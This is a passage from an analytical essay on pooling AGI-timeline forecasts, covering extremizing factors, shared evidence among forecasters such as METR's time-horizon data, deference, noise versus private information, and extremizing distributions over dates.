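A fitted factor also improves forecasts only on average, over many questions. One tournament question asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and gradually lowered their forecasts. Then, in December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, where 2 is the worst possible score. A constant forecast of 15% would have scored about the same. Extremizing that forecast by a factor of 2 would have lowered it to 3% and worsened the score to 1.88. In a tournament,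 the same factor's gains on dozens of other questions can offset such a loss. The arrival of AGI is a single event, even if forecasters are asked about it for every year from 2027 to 2100.

The nearest substitute is to fit an extremizing factor to the same forecasters' predictions on resolved AI questions, such as whether a model would reach a given benchmark score by a given date. This would at least keep the crowd and the subject the same. It would still require assuming that the crowd stays equally underconfident over the whole forecast period, and on Metaculus most of the measured underconfidence disappeared within a few years.

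## How much evidence AGI forecasters share

The overlap model needs a value for λ, or at least a rough idea of whether it is closer to 0.5 or to 0.95. Estimating λ for AGI forecasts requires finding out what the forecasters relied on. Some have published their reasoning, a few have published the inputs to their models, and one survey asked respondents which people's views they follow. Nearly all of this material comes from people who write about AI risk online. It is much less informative about the thousands of researchers who answer surveys, or the generalists who forecast on Metaculus.

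### The common sources

Among people who discuss AI risk online, the best-known early source was a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then estimated when someone could afford that much. This method, known as biological anchors, gave a median of about 2050, which Cotra later revised to about 2040.

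Readers could put their own numbers into Cotra's model. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (Clarke, 2022) gives the example of someone who does this after 30 minutes' reflection and gets a median of 2030, without knowing whether to accept all of the report's assumptions. That date is at least ten years earlier than Cotra's, but most of the reasoning behind it is Cotra's. A commenter on Clarke's post objected that the model makes no real attempt to reproduce the historical record. If the objection is right, every forecast made with the model has this weakness, whatever numbers were used.

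A chart from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, later became at least as important. METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it would take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. In December 2025, the summary of the talk *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (Ududec, 2025) described METR's data as underpinning many AI timeline forecasts. Several forecasters have documented what they took from the data.

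| Forecast | What it took from METR's data |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | A doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically |
| AI Futures Model, original version | The computation needed to automate coding |
| Cotra, January 2026 | A doubling time of a little over six months, shortened slightly for the main forecast |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2026 | Current doubling times of 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland) |

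The first row comes from Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, and the third from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra worked at METR by the time she wrote it. For the last row, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) call the chart the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation, despite its flaws, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

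Any error in the chart therefore affects all of these forecasts. Cotra reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She attributes the wide interval to the test having few tasks long enough to challenge the model. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that interval spans more than a year of progress. The measurement problem persists, according to METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

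The AI 2027 scenario is another common reference point. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published it in 2025 as a detailed account of how AI might progress until the end of 2027. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had, but by November 2026 the group had moved its dates much earlier again. Anyone who still quotes the original scenario is relying on a forecast that the group has replaced at least twice.

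*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) also measures progress against the scenario. It estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. Kokotajlo and colleagues used the 65% figure as supporting evidence that AI would automate coding in 2028.

The Metaculus forecast differs from the other sources because it consists entirely of other people's judgements. Someone who moves their own forecast towards it takes in whatever its users know, including anything they learned from Cotra or METR. If they then submit that forecast to Metaculus, the site counts it as a new one.

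These sources also draw on one another. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that one of its researchers had published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, whose original version relied on METR's measurements. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explained one of Kokotajlo's inputs, the time the speed-up from AI coding tools takes to double. The data suggested about 3.5 months, but Kokotajlo used 5 because he was "partly deferring" to Lifland and Greenblatt. Averaging the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt would therefore count some of the same judgements more than once.

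### Do AGI timelines come from ten people?

Clarke suspected that few of the people who quote a date for AGI have worked one out for themselves. If so, people treat one another's views as independent when those views all come from the same ten or so people. Clarke warned that this would make them too sure of their dates, because hearing the same view repeatedly feels like hearing new evidence. Clarke proposed that people name the person they are deferring to instead of just saying "median 2040".

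The figure of ten was a guess, so Clarke ran a survey. In October 2022, 91 users of two online forums, the EA Forum and LessWrong, named the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports that the two most common answers were "myself" and Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any of the others. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next.

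Some of these names are not separate sources. Clarke grouped Cotra, Christiano, Karnofsky and the biological-anchors report together because their views depend on similar assumptions or arguments. Clarke also suspected that some of the less popular names defer to the popular ones. If so, the totals understate deference to the popular names.

On the other hand, the answers were more varied than Clarke had expected, and more people said they relied on their own view. One commenter doubted the second finding, since people may not like to admit that they have no view of their own. The respondents were volunteers, and the survey predates METR's time-horizon chart and AI 2027. The survey is good evidence that a few names had wide influence in one community in 2022, but it can't show how much evidence today's forecasters share.

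Even if Clarke's guess is right, it doesn't settle how much to extremize. Suppose everyone in a large crowd copies one of ten sources, and each source has the same number of followers. The crowd then contains ten forecasts, however many people repeat them, and the right extremizing factor depends on how much evidence the ten sources share. The table uses the overlap formula and assumes that each source used only a small part of the relevant evidence.

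| Overlap between the ten sources | Extremizing factor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

Ten people would justify a very large correction if each had studied something different, but almost none if they had all studied METR's chart. The documented links between Cotra, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt make the lower rows more plausible for this community, although each of them knows things that the others don't.

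Copying causes a different problem when some sources are more popular than others. If 40% of the crowd copies one source and the rest divide evenly among nine others, the average gives the popular source six times as much weight as each of the others. No extremizing factor can correct this. The aggregator would have to know who copied whom and count each source once.

### Reading the same evidence and copying a conclusion

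Two people who study the same chart share evidence, but each judges separately what it implies. If one adopts the other's AGI date, they also share that judgment and any mistake in it.

Suppose ten people independently read the same report and each misjudges its implications by about 0.5 units of log odds. If their errors are unrelated, their average is off by only about 0.16. If one person reads the report and the other nine copy the result, the average is still off by about 0.5. Neither group has information beyond the report, so there is no reason in either case to push the average further from the baseline. But reading the same report hurts the accuracy of the average less than copying one reader does.

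Clarke makes a similar distinction, defining deference as taking account of what other people believe, and how trustworthy they seem, without engaging with their arguments. Someone who adopts an argument because they find it persuasive is not deferring.

In practice the two are hard to tell apart. Emrik, a commenter on the post, argued that people who hear technical reasons for a date often use them as an excuse to defer to the speaker. The reasons are also filtered, because the speaker may not know or mention the counterarguments. Clarke admitted to often deferring in this way. If Emrik is right, the survey's "myself" answers include some deference the respondents didn't notice.

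Emrik also pointed to Anderson and Holt's laboratory experiments on information cascades, in which people choose one after another and see the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. After a few matching choices, it becomes reasonable to ignore one's own evidence and follow the crowd, so everyone can end up with the wrong answer if the first few people happen to choose it. Forecasters who quote only a median year similarly leave out the evidence behind it, which is another reason for people to explain where their dates came from, as Clarke requested.

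A group can also share gaps in its evidence. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied to Clarke that people worried about AI risk collectively reject certain critics and ignore whole fields, such as cognitive science and the history of technology. If so, their forecasts would all lack the same evidence, and recruiting more people from the same community wouldn't supply it.

Aaron Mai, another commenter, noted that "deference" can refer to different calculations. If someone gives an event a 60% chance and then hears that an expert gives it 55%, moving towards the expert's forecast would lower the 60%. Mai suggested multiplying the two sets of odds instead. This would raise the forecast to 65%, because it treats any forecast above 50% as evidence for the event. Multiplying is right only if both people started from 50% and have no evidence in common. Someone who formed the 60% forecast partly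 from the expert's essays would be counting those essays twice.

Copying can still improve a forecast. Evan Gaensbauer recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people expected AI to reach a certain capability very soon. He traced the claim through their friends to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later. Copying Hassabis made their forecasts more accurate because he knew something they didn't, but together those forecasts were still only one piece of evidence.

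### How one error can spread

AI companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret, so outsiders estimate it from prices, hardware purchases and model speeds. In December 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that such estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some of these models advanced the frontier, and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

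The correction affected several other estimates at once. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov, who had published detailed outside estimates, reworked his figures for the Claude Opus 4 models.

| Quantity | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training, in Nvidia H100 chips | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Parameters active at one time | 650 billion | 450 billion |
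| Words or word fragments of training text per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Share of the hardware's capacity in use when the model runs | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Operations in the first training run of a 2027 frontier model | 6 × 10²⁷ (8-bit) | 1.5 × 10²⁷ (16-bit) |

The guesses changed together because Nesov had derived them from one another. A smaller training run implied a smaller model, which would be cheaper to run, so Nesov had to assume less efficient use of the hardware to match Anthropic's likely profit margins. Another forecaster who had borrowed any of the earlier numbers would have repeated part of the same mistake. Nesov also pointed out that "most" Claude models need not include the largest ones, which could have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

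The error could change forecast AGI dates through estimates of algorithmic progress. Suppose matching a new model's performance with the methods of two years ago would have taken 3 × 10²⁷ operations. If outsiders think the company used 3 × 10²⁶, they conclude that methods became 10 times more efficient, a factor of about 3.2 per year. If the company used a quarter of that, methods became 40 times more efficient, a factor of about 6.3 per year.

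Suppose that AGI needs another thousandfold increase in computation and efficiency combined, and that computation triples every year. AGI would arrive in 3.1 years at the slower rate of algorithmic progress and in 2.3 years at the faster rate. Everyone who used the public estimate would forecast AGI about nine months too late. The size of this error depends on how outsiders estimated earlier training runs. If they had overestimated training runs by the same proportion two years earlier, the errors would cancel and the growth rate would be right.

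Forecasters who extrapolate METR's time horizons over calendar time would avoid this error, because that trend doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of training compute. A pool with both kinds of forecast is less exposed to errors in either source.

Averaging doesn't reduce an error that every forecaster shares, and extremizing enlarges it. Suppose the compute error lowered every forecast by 0.3 in log odds, so that the pool was at 30% instead of 37%. Extremizing away from 50% with a factor of 1.5 would turn 30% into 22% and 37% into 31%, widening the gap from about seven percentage points to nine. If eight forecasters had instead made unrelated errors of the same size, averaging would have cut the typical error to about 0.1 in log odds before extremizing enlarged it.

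### What insiders know

Anthropic's staff knew the true training compute figures all along. A pool that included them would have contained private evidence, which is the situation extremizing is meant for. However, McCandlish, who believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, says the company has no access to their training data. Researchers at different AI companies therefore have private evidence that neither their competitors nor the public have.

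METR's recent work at Anthropic gives some idea of how much evidence outsiders lack. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that over 11 weeks METR reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

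METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR also had a private version of the company's August risk report. The public version described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, with a higher figure plausible.

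Private evidence can be ambiguous. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remain very uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies.

Insiders may also be biased. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that AI made their coding about four times as fast. A METR study of developers found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Lifland and colleagues still think the employees probably overestimated, and Kokotajlo settled on a factor of two.

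METR's published conclusion became shared evidence. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all six authors now expected AI to be able to replace a leading company's human researchers in 2027. METR's report was the biggest of their many reasons. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one they inferred from the report.

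Readers of the public report could check only part of METR's reasoning, so much of this change was deference in Clarke's sense. Deferring may well have been sensible, since METR had seen far more than they had. But six people who move their dates after reading the same report don't independently confirm it. If METR's lower figure of 1.4 is closer to the truth, all six may have moved too far.

The methods in the November update overlap too. The update compared several ways of extrapolating to the same milestone, and most gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. One method used METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, another used Anthropic's graph of how much of its research AI had automated, and others used employees' reports of how much faster they worked. Much of their agreement could therefore come from using data about the same company.

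### Pushing within groups and between them

Evidence probably overlaps heavily among people who read the same forums and follow the same forecasters, and less between that community and others. Clarke was surprised that so few respondents deferred to surveys of AI researchers, and had also expected them to give Metaculus more weight. But Vasco Grilo, a commenter, noted that the research group Epoch had given Metaculus and Samotsvety more weight than the respondents did, and Cotra less. The AI researchers who answer surveys also have direct experience of their own research areas, which forum users mostly lack.

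None of these sources gives a value of λ for an AGI pool. Clarke's survey comes closest, but Clarke asked only for names, not how much each person had influenced a forecast. A better survey could have forecasters list their main sources and then say what they would forecast if one of those sources were worthless. If everyone's dates moved together when they assumed METR's chart was worthless, the overlap would be high.

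The overlap model does show how to treat groups once someone supplies the numbers. Take G large groups of equal size. Let λ_w be the overlap between two members of the same group and λ_b the overlap between members of different groups. If each forecaster used only a small part of the relevant evidence, the extremizing factor for the average of all the groups, on the probit scale, is about

$$\frac{G}{\lambda_w + (G-1)\lambda_b}$$

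Multiplying each group's average by 1/λ_w corrects for private evidence within the group, and the rest of the total factor corrects for evidence that the groups don't share. The table gives an invented example with three groups, such as company insiders, surveyed researchers and generalist forecasters. Each group gives the same event a 30% chance, the overlap within every group is 0.9 and the baseline is 50%. For the last column, the total factor multiplies the probit of 30% (−0.524), not its log odds.

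| Overlap between groups | Factor within each group | Further factor between groups | Total factor | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 2.08 | 2.31 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 1.42 | 1.58 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 1.20 | 26% |

Extremizing one group's forecast alone would lower it only from 30% to 28%. Most of the correction in the first two rows comes from agreement between groups that know different things. A second panel from a different community can therefore add more information than another thousand users of the same platform.

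To use this, the aggregator should average the forecasts within each group before combining the groups. Putting 1,900 Metaculus users and eight Samotsvety members into one list would give the smaller group almost no weight. The groups also have to answer the same question, which the existing AGI pools don't. Whether extremizing raises or lowers the pooled forecast still depends on the baseline.

Insiders are a difficult case because they can read all the public sources as well as their own data. If they have used everything the other groups know and interpreted it soundly, the best pooled forecast is their own. They are then in the same position as Ben, who had read Ann's report and a second one. The other groups still help if they correct the insiders' bias or know something the insiders ignored.

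The right extremizing factor can also change when a company publishes its data. A month after OpenAI published a similar curve, Kaplan's article included one showing how well successive Anthropic models had learned to predict text. Once forecasters in every group have used those figures, agreement between the groups is weaker evidence, and the pooled forecast needs less extremizing.

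## Whether disagreement among AGI forecasters is information or noise

People who have read the same sources still disagree widely about AGI. In 2022, Samotsvety's eleven forecasts of the probability of AGI within 20 years ranged from 10% to 70%, although most of the group had read the same report. Under the Gaussian overlap model, such disagreement implies that the members used different evidence, which justifies extremizing their average. That inference is wrong if they mostly made different mistakes.

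### How disagreement passes for private evidence

Suppose five forecasters put the chance of AGI by a certain year at 10%, 20%, 35%, 60% and 80%. Their probits are −1.28, −0.84, −0.39, 0.25 and 0.84. The average is −0.28, which corresponds to a pooled forecast of 39%.

The overlap model has two unknowns, the information share δ and the overlap λ. The average squared probit indicates δ, and the variance between the probits then indicates λ. The expected values are

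$$\text{mean square} = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\delta(1-\lambda)}{1-\delta}$$

For the five forecasts, the mean square is about 0.65, so δ is about 0.40. The variance is about 0.72. Dividing the variance by the mean square gives 1 − λ = 1.10, or an overlap of −0.10. An overlap can't be negative, so the closest allowed value is zero, which would mean that the five forecasters have no evidence in common.

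This is a rough fit that matches two averages to five numbers. In the original paper, Satopää and colleagues use maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed forecasts most probable. The two methods agree whenever the rough answer is possible, but here it isn't, because five people who each used 40% of the evidence with no overlap would have used 200% of it between them. If the evidence consists of a common core and separate private parts, maximum likelihood gives δ = 0.22 and λ = 0.11. The extremizing factor is then 6.4, and the pooled forecast falls from 39% to 4%, well below the lowest of the five forecasts.

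Dropping the common core gives a stranger result, a pooled forecast of 0%. The best fit then has exactly two of the five forecasters seeing each piece of evidence, and in that arrangement their forecasts together reveal all the evidence.

The same calculation gives a sensible answer for Samotsvety's eight forecasts of AGI by 2030, which ranged from 20% to 40%. The estimated overlap is 0.85 and the extremizing factor is 1.18, so the pooled forecast moves from 30% to 27%. The model makes a small correction when forecasters nearly agree and a very large one when they disagree widely, although wide disagreement would usually make a reader less sure of the average.

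Setting the overlap to a more realistic value avoids the extreme correction but does not explain the spread in the forecasts. With λ = 0.9 and δ = 0.40, the factor for the five forecasters is 1.12 and the pooled forecast is 38%. The expected variance between their probits is 0.07, less than a tenth of the actual variance.

### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) extends the overlap model to forecasters who make mistakes. In its example, forecasters estimate the chance that two flips of a fair coin both land heads, which is 25% before anyone sees a flip.

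A forecaster who sees the first of two fair coin flips puts the chance of two heads at 50% after heads and 0% after tails. All of the variation in these forecasts is information, because the forecast is higher when two heads are more likely. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 60% or 0%. That forecaster's average is 30% instead of 25%, a bias of 5 percentage points.

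A forecaster adds noise when they see two flips and don't realise that one is irrelevant. They say 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. Their forecasts still average 25%, so they are unbiased, but the variance is 0.1875 and the covariance with the outcome is only 0.0625. The remaining two-thirds of the variance is noise. The mistake also makes the forecaster overconfident. The event happens only half the time when they say 100%, and one time in six when they say 0%.

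In the full model, bias is the average error in how forecasters add up the evidence, information is the part of the variation in their forecasts that correlates with the outcome, and noise is the rest. Noise therefore includes misreadings, memory lapses and the difficulty of turning a vague hunch into a number. The model assumes forecasters don't know how noisy they are. If they did, they would already have moved their answers towards the baseline.

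Satopää and colleagues fitted this model to the geopolitical tournament, using forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. The table covers comparisons on 140 questions. An information value of 1 would mean perfect foresight, and noise has no upper limit.

| Group | Information | Noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.32 | 1.02 | 0.19 |
| Trained teams | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
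| Superforecasters | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

About half of the superforecasters' advantage over untrained people comes from lower noise. Across groups, removing all noise would cut the Brier score by roughly half. Removing all bias would cut it by about a quarter, as would supplying all missing information.

These estimates also show how much to discount a single forecast. With a 50% baseline and no bias, a 90% forecast from one superforecaster would justify a probability of about 76%, and the same forecast from an untrained person would justify about 60%.

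### What noise does to the extremizing factor

Noise is easy to add to the overlap formula. Let ν be the amount of noise in each forecast, on the same scale as δ. If people's errors are independent, the multiplier γ from the earlier derivation becomes

$$\gamma = \frac{N}{(N-1)\lambda + 1 + \nu/\delta}$$

and the rest of the formula stays the same. The extremizing factor falls below 1 when ν/δ is greater than (N − 1)(1 − λ). For five people with an overlap of 0.9, that threshold is 0.4. The superforecasters' ratio of noise to information was about 0.47, so even five of them would need slight anti-extremizing if they shared that much evidence.

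In a large crowd, independent errors cancel and the factor again approaches 1/λ. With an overlap of 0.9, noise would have to be nearly ten times as large as information before a crowd of 100 needed anti-extremizing.

The five invented forecasts are compatible with very different corrections.

| Assumption | Factor | 39% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, best-fitting overlap (0.11) | 6.4 | 4% |
| No noise, overlap of 0.9 | 1.12 | 38% |
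| Overlap of 0.9, noise about five times information | 0.51 | 44% |

In the last row, δ is 0.1 and ν is 0.49, which reproduces the mean square of the probits. These values give an expected variance of 0.55, reasonably close to the actual 0.72. Without noise, the common-core model can't produce an expected variance above 0.25 for five forecasters, whatever the values of δ and λ. Noise is therefore a better explanation of this spread, though five forecasts are too few to establish how much noise there is.

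Shared errors don't cancel, so they can make anti-extremizing appropriate in a crowd of any size. With an overlap of 0.9 and shared noise equal to 30% of the information, γ approaches 1/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.83, as the crowd grows.

Satopää and colleagues consider it difficult, "arguably impossible", to separate noise from bias in forecasts of a single event. Separating noise from private evidence also requires many resolved questions. Their comparisons used between 87 and 191.

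### Treating excess disagreement as noise

Satopää (2022), in *Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions*, proposes a way to pool forecasts of one event without data from resolved questions. Private evidence can produce only a limited amount of disagreement, because everyone's evidence comes from the same limited pool. The method attributes any disagreement beyond that limit to noise. It then considers every way of splitting the remaining disagreement between noise and private evidence, and gives more weight to the splits that fit the forecasts better.

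On the tournament data, the method improved the Brier score by around 20% over simple averaging and by 10% to 25% over other common methods. Almost all of the gain came from better calibration. With fewer than about 20 forecasters and a lot of noise, the method can pull the average towards the baseline instead of pushing it away.

Satopää's method still has trouble with forecasters who share their evidence. In a later study of pooling methods, Satopää and colleagues formed crowds of ten from the tournament, combining members of one team with zero to ten people who had worked alone, and tried 250 random crowds for each mix. When nearly everyone came from the same team, the method did worse than a plain average of the probits. It always assumes that some of the disagreement comes from private evidence, but the teammates' disagreement was probably almost all noise.

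For superforecasters, a plain average did about as well as any of the more complicated methods, except shortly before a question resolved. Satopää and colleagues conclude that most of the superforecasters' disagreement was probably noise. This is the most direct support for not extremizing the average forecast of a small, skilled AGI panel.

They also recommend averaging for long-range forecasts, after giving every forecaster relevant base rates. They argue that people are often equally ignorant about the distant future and that private evidence matters more as an event approaches. At the start of the Syrian civil war, for example, few people had inside information about how it would end. The argument fits forecasts of AGI in the 2040s better than forecasts of AGI in the next year or two. But the longest horizon in their analysis was 60 days, so the data don't directly test forecasts made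 decades ahead.

Extremizing helped untrained people on the longer forecasts within those 60 days, though mainly by reducing bias. The researchers had worded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, and change happened only about a fifth of the time. Forecasters overestimated the chance of change, and moving their average away from 50% usually lowered it. The same correction would help with AGI dates only if forecasters also overestimate the chance of AGI by a given date.

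Satopää's method is also limited for AGI because it doesn't allow for errors that several forecasters share, and it needs the forecasters' common prior. The researchers used 50% when they had no better prior, but that is hard to justify for AGI arriving in any particular year.

An extreme forecast is not a reliable sign of special knowledge. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* analyses more than 169,000 numerical estimates and forecasts from 73 datasets. It reports that people strayed far from the consensus more often than a normal distribution predicts, and about equally often whatever their expertise. We should therefore expect a few very early or very late AGI dates in any large group of forecasters.

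A dissenting minority sometimes knows more than the majority. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* uses the skew of the forecasts to detect such a minority, then moves the pooled forecast towards or away from it, depending on whether minorities in past data were more accurate than majorities. An AGI pool with a few very high probabilities for 2028 would be skewed the same way whether those forecasts came from company insiders or from people who had overreacted to a product launch, and there are no past AGI arrivals from which to judge which is more likely.

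### Different starting points

Two people can also disagree because they started from different priors. Suppose Carla begins with a 10% chance of AGI by some date and David begins with 50%. They read the same report, and both correctly conclude that it doubles the odds. Carla now says 18% and David says 67%.

If two forecasters read the same report and the average of their log odds moves from 25% to 40%, neither has private evidence, so the pool needs no extremizing. If they had read different reports, each of which independently doubled the odds, the combined evidence would justify doubling the odds twice, which would raise the pool to 57%. That adjustment doubles the pool's distance from 25% in log odds. Extremizing away from 50% would lower the pool in both cases, because 40% is below 50%.

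An organiser couldn't learn any of this from the two final forecasts and would need to ask Carla and David where they started and what moved them. Satopää and colleagues similarly suggest that forecasters first look for an appropriate base rate and then adjust it for the evidence. They note that sharing different base rates and historical analogies can expose mistakes and help people reconcile their forecasts.

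### Different readings of the same evidence

Disagreement can count as information even when people share the same source, as with the students who guessed weights from the same photographs. Satopää and colleagues also describe two people who follow the same campaign speech, one focusing on what the candidate says and the other on how the audience reacts.

Forecasters can also draw different information from METR's time-horizon chart. One might notice that the trend has sped up, while another might know that the test tasks are tidier than real work. Someone who understood both points would use both, but averaging the two forecasts would give each point too little weight. It makes sense to treat these readings as private evidence even though the chart is public.

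Forecasters often give competing answers to the same question. If one believes that the time horizon will keep doubling every four months and another expects every seven months, a third person has to decide how likely each is to be right and can't simply add the two beliefs together. If the two trends are equally plausible, and AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by some date on the faster trend and a 20% chance on the slower one, the right forecast is the plain mean, 40%, with no extremizing.

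It helps to ask whether a well-informed person would combine two readings or choose between them. Many arguments about AGI call for some of both. For example, two people may have sound but different reasons for the trends they prefer, but they can't both be right about which trend will hold. Written explanations would help an aggregator make this judgment, which is impossible from a list of dates.

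### What happened when forecasters exchanged arguments

If people disagree because they have different evidence, exchanging it should bring them closer together. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022, is a partial test of this. It included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, though only some of them answered the AGI questions. Participants worked in teams, revised their forecasts and could win prizes for good written arguments.

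Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports the change in the standard deviation of the forecasts, a measure of their spread. One question asked about "advanced AI", meaning a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests. The other asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
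|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | 38% less spread (32 to 34 people) | 35% more spread (9 people) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | 42% less spread (27 to 32 people) | 207% more spread (5 people) |

The superforecasters may have converged because they shared private evidence, corrected one another's mistakes or deferred to more confident teammates. How their average moved could help distinguish these explanations. Combining private evidence should usually push the average further from its baseline, whereas correcting random mistakes should leave it roughly where it was.

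The scoring gave forecasters another reason to converge. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions that would take decades to resolve, so a forecaster could gain by moving towards the others without having learned anything about AI.

The experts' results look like evidence against the simple overlap model, since exchanging arguments should have increased the overlap in their information and reduced the spread of their forecasts. They may have disagreed about how to interpret the arguments, and discussion may have made each side more certain. But nine people are too few to conclude much from. If nine experts gave dates at two-year intervals from 2038 to 2054, and the last of them moved from 2054 to 2062, the standard deviation would rise by a third. With only five people, one change of mind can affect the spread even more.

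Discussion also left a large gap between the groups. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, compared with 2046 for the AI experts, and Hadshar notes that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about anything else in the tournament.

### Contradictions and definitions

A survey after the tournament contains clearer evidence of noise. Its 23 AI experts gave a median 15% chance that world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but a median 5% chance that this would happen by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 also happens by 2100, so at least some of the experts contradicted themselves. One question called the event "transformative AI" and the other described it as economic growth, and this difference in wording apparently affected the answers more than the 30 extra years did.

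Organisers could measure some of the noise in AGI forecasts without waiting for AGI, by asking the same people the same question in different words. If only the wording changes, private evidence can't explain why someone's answer does. This check would miss consistent mistakes, such as misreading METR's chart the same way every time.

The definition of AGI can have an even larger effect. The superforecasters' median date implies at least a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2070. In the later survey, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance by 2070 of AGI, defined as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or transform the economy just as deeply.

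Two people with identical beliefs could answer 50% and 13% if they had different definitions of AGI in mind. Averaging their log odds gives 28%, which is not the probability of either event, and extremizing cannot correct for the difference in definitions.

### Does a small spread call for less extremizing?

In the comments on Sevilla's post, Neyman conjectured that less spread among forecasts warrants less extremizing. He thought a rule that also used the variance of the forecasts might do better than his own constant factor, and he hoped to have formal results later.

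This rule of thumb is sensible, and it works for Samotsvety's eight closely grouped forecasts. But a small spread doesn't guarantee that the forecasters share most of their information. The two coin observers who saw different flips land heads gave identical forecasts, yet the right extremizing factor was 2. The spread can also be small because people saw the pooled forecast before they answered.

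The reverse rule, that a wide spread warrants more extremizing, is much less reliable. It holds only if the additional spread comes from private evidence rather than from noise, different priors or different definitions. If the eleven Samotsvety members who ranged from 10% to 70% had an overlap of 0.9, their average would need anti-extremizing once each forecast contained more noise than information.

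## Extremizing a distribution over dates

The corrections so far change one probability at a time. A distribution over dates gives the probability of AGI by each date, and the corrected probabilities can't decrease at later dates. For example, the chance of AGI by 2035 can't be lower than the chance by 2030. Some ways of extremizing the distribution break this requirement, and others satisfy it but give a misleading picture of when AGI will arrive.

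### The 50% rule at every date

The simplest method applies the earlier log-odds formula at every date, with the same factor d and a baseline of 50%. In terms of F, the pooled probability of AGI by some date, the new probability is

$$G = \frac{F^d}{F^d + (1-F)^d}$$

G rises whenever F does, and the two are equal at 0%, 50% and 100%. G is therefore always a valid cumulative distribution with the same median date as F. The same holds on the probit scale. *Combining Predictive Distributions* notes that a weighted sum of forecasters' probits gives a valid distribution even if the weights sum to more than 1.

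The table applies the rule to an invented pool.

| Date | Pooled probability | After d = 1.25 | After d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 20% | 15% | 6% |
| By 2035 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| By 2050 | 80% | 85% | 94% |

Extremizing thins both tails. With d = 2, the range of dates that held the middle half of the probability now holds 80% of it. Statisticians call the resulting curves the odd log-logistic family, and the density formula in *New results and regression model for the exponentiated odd log-logistic Weibull family* (2022) implies that extremizing multiplies the density at the median by d.

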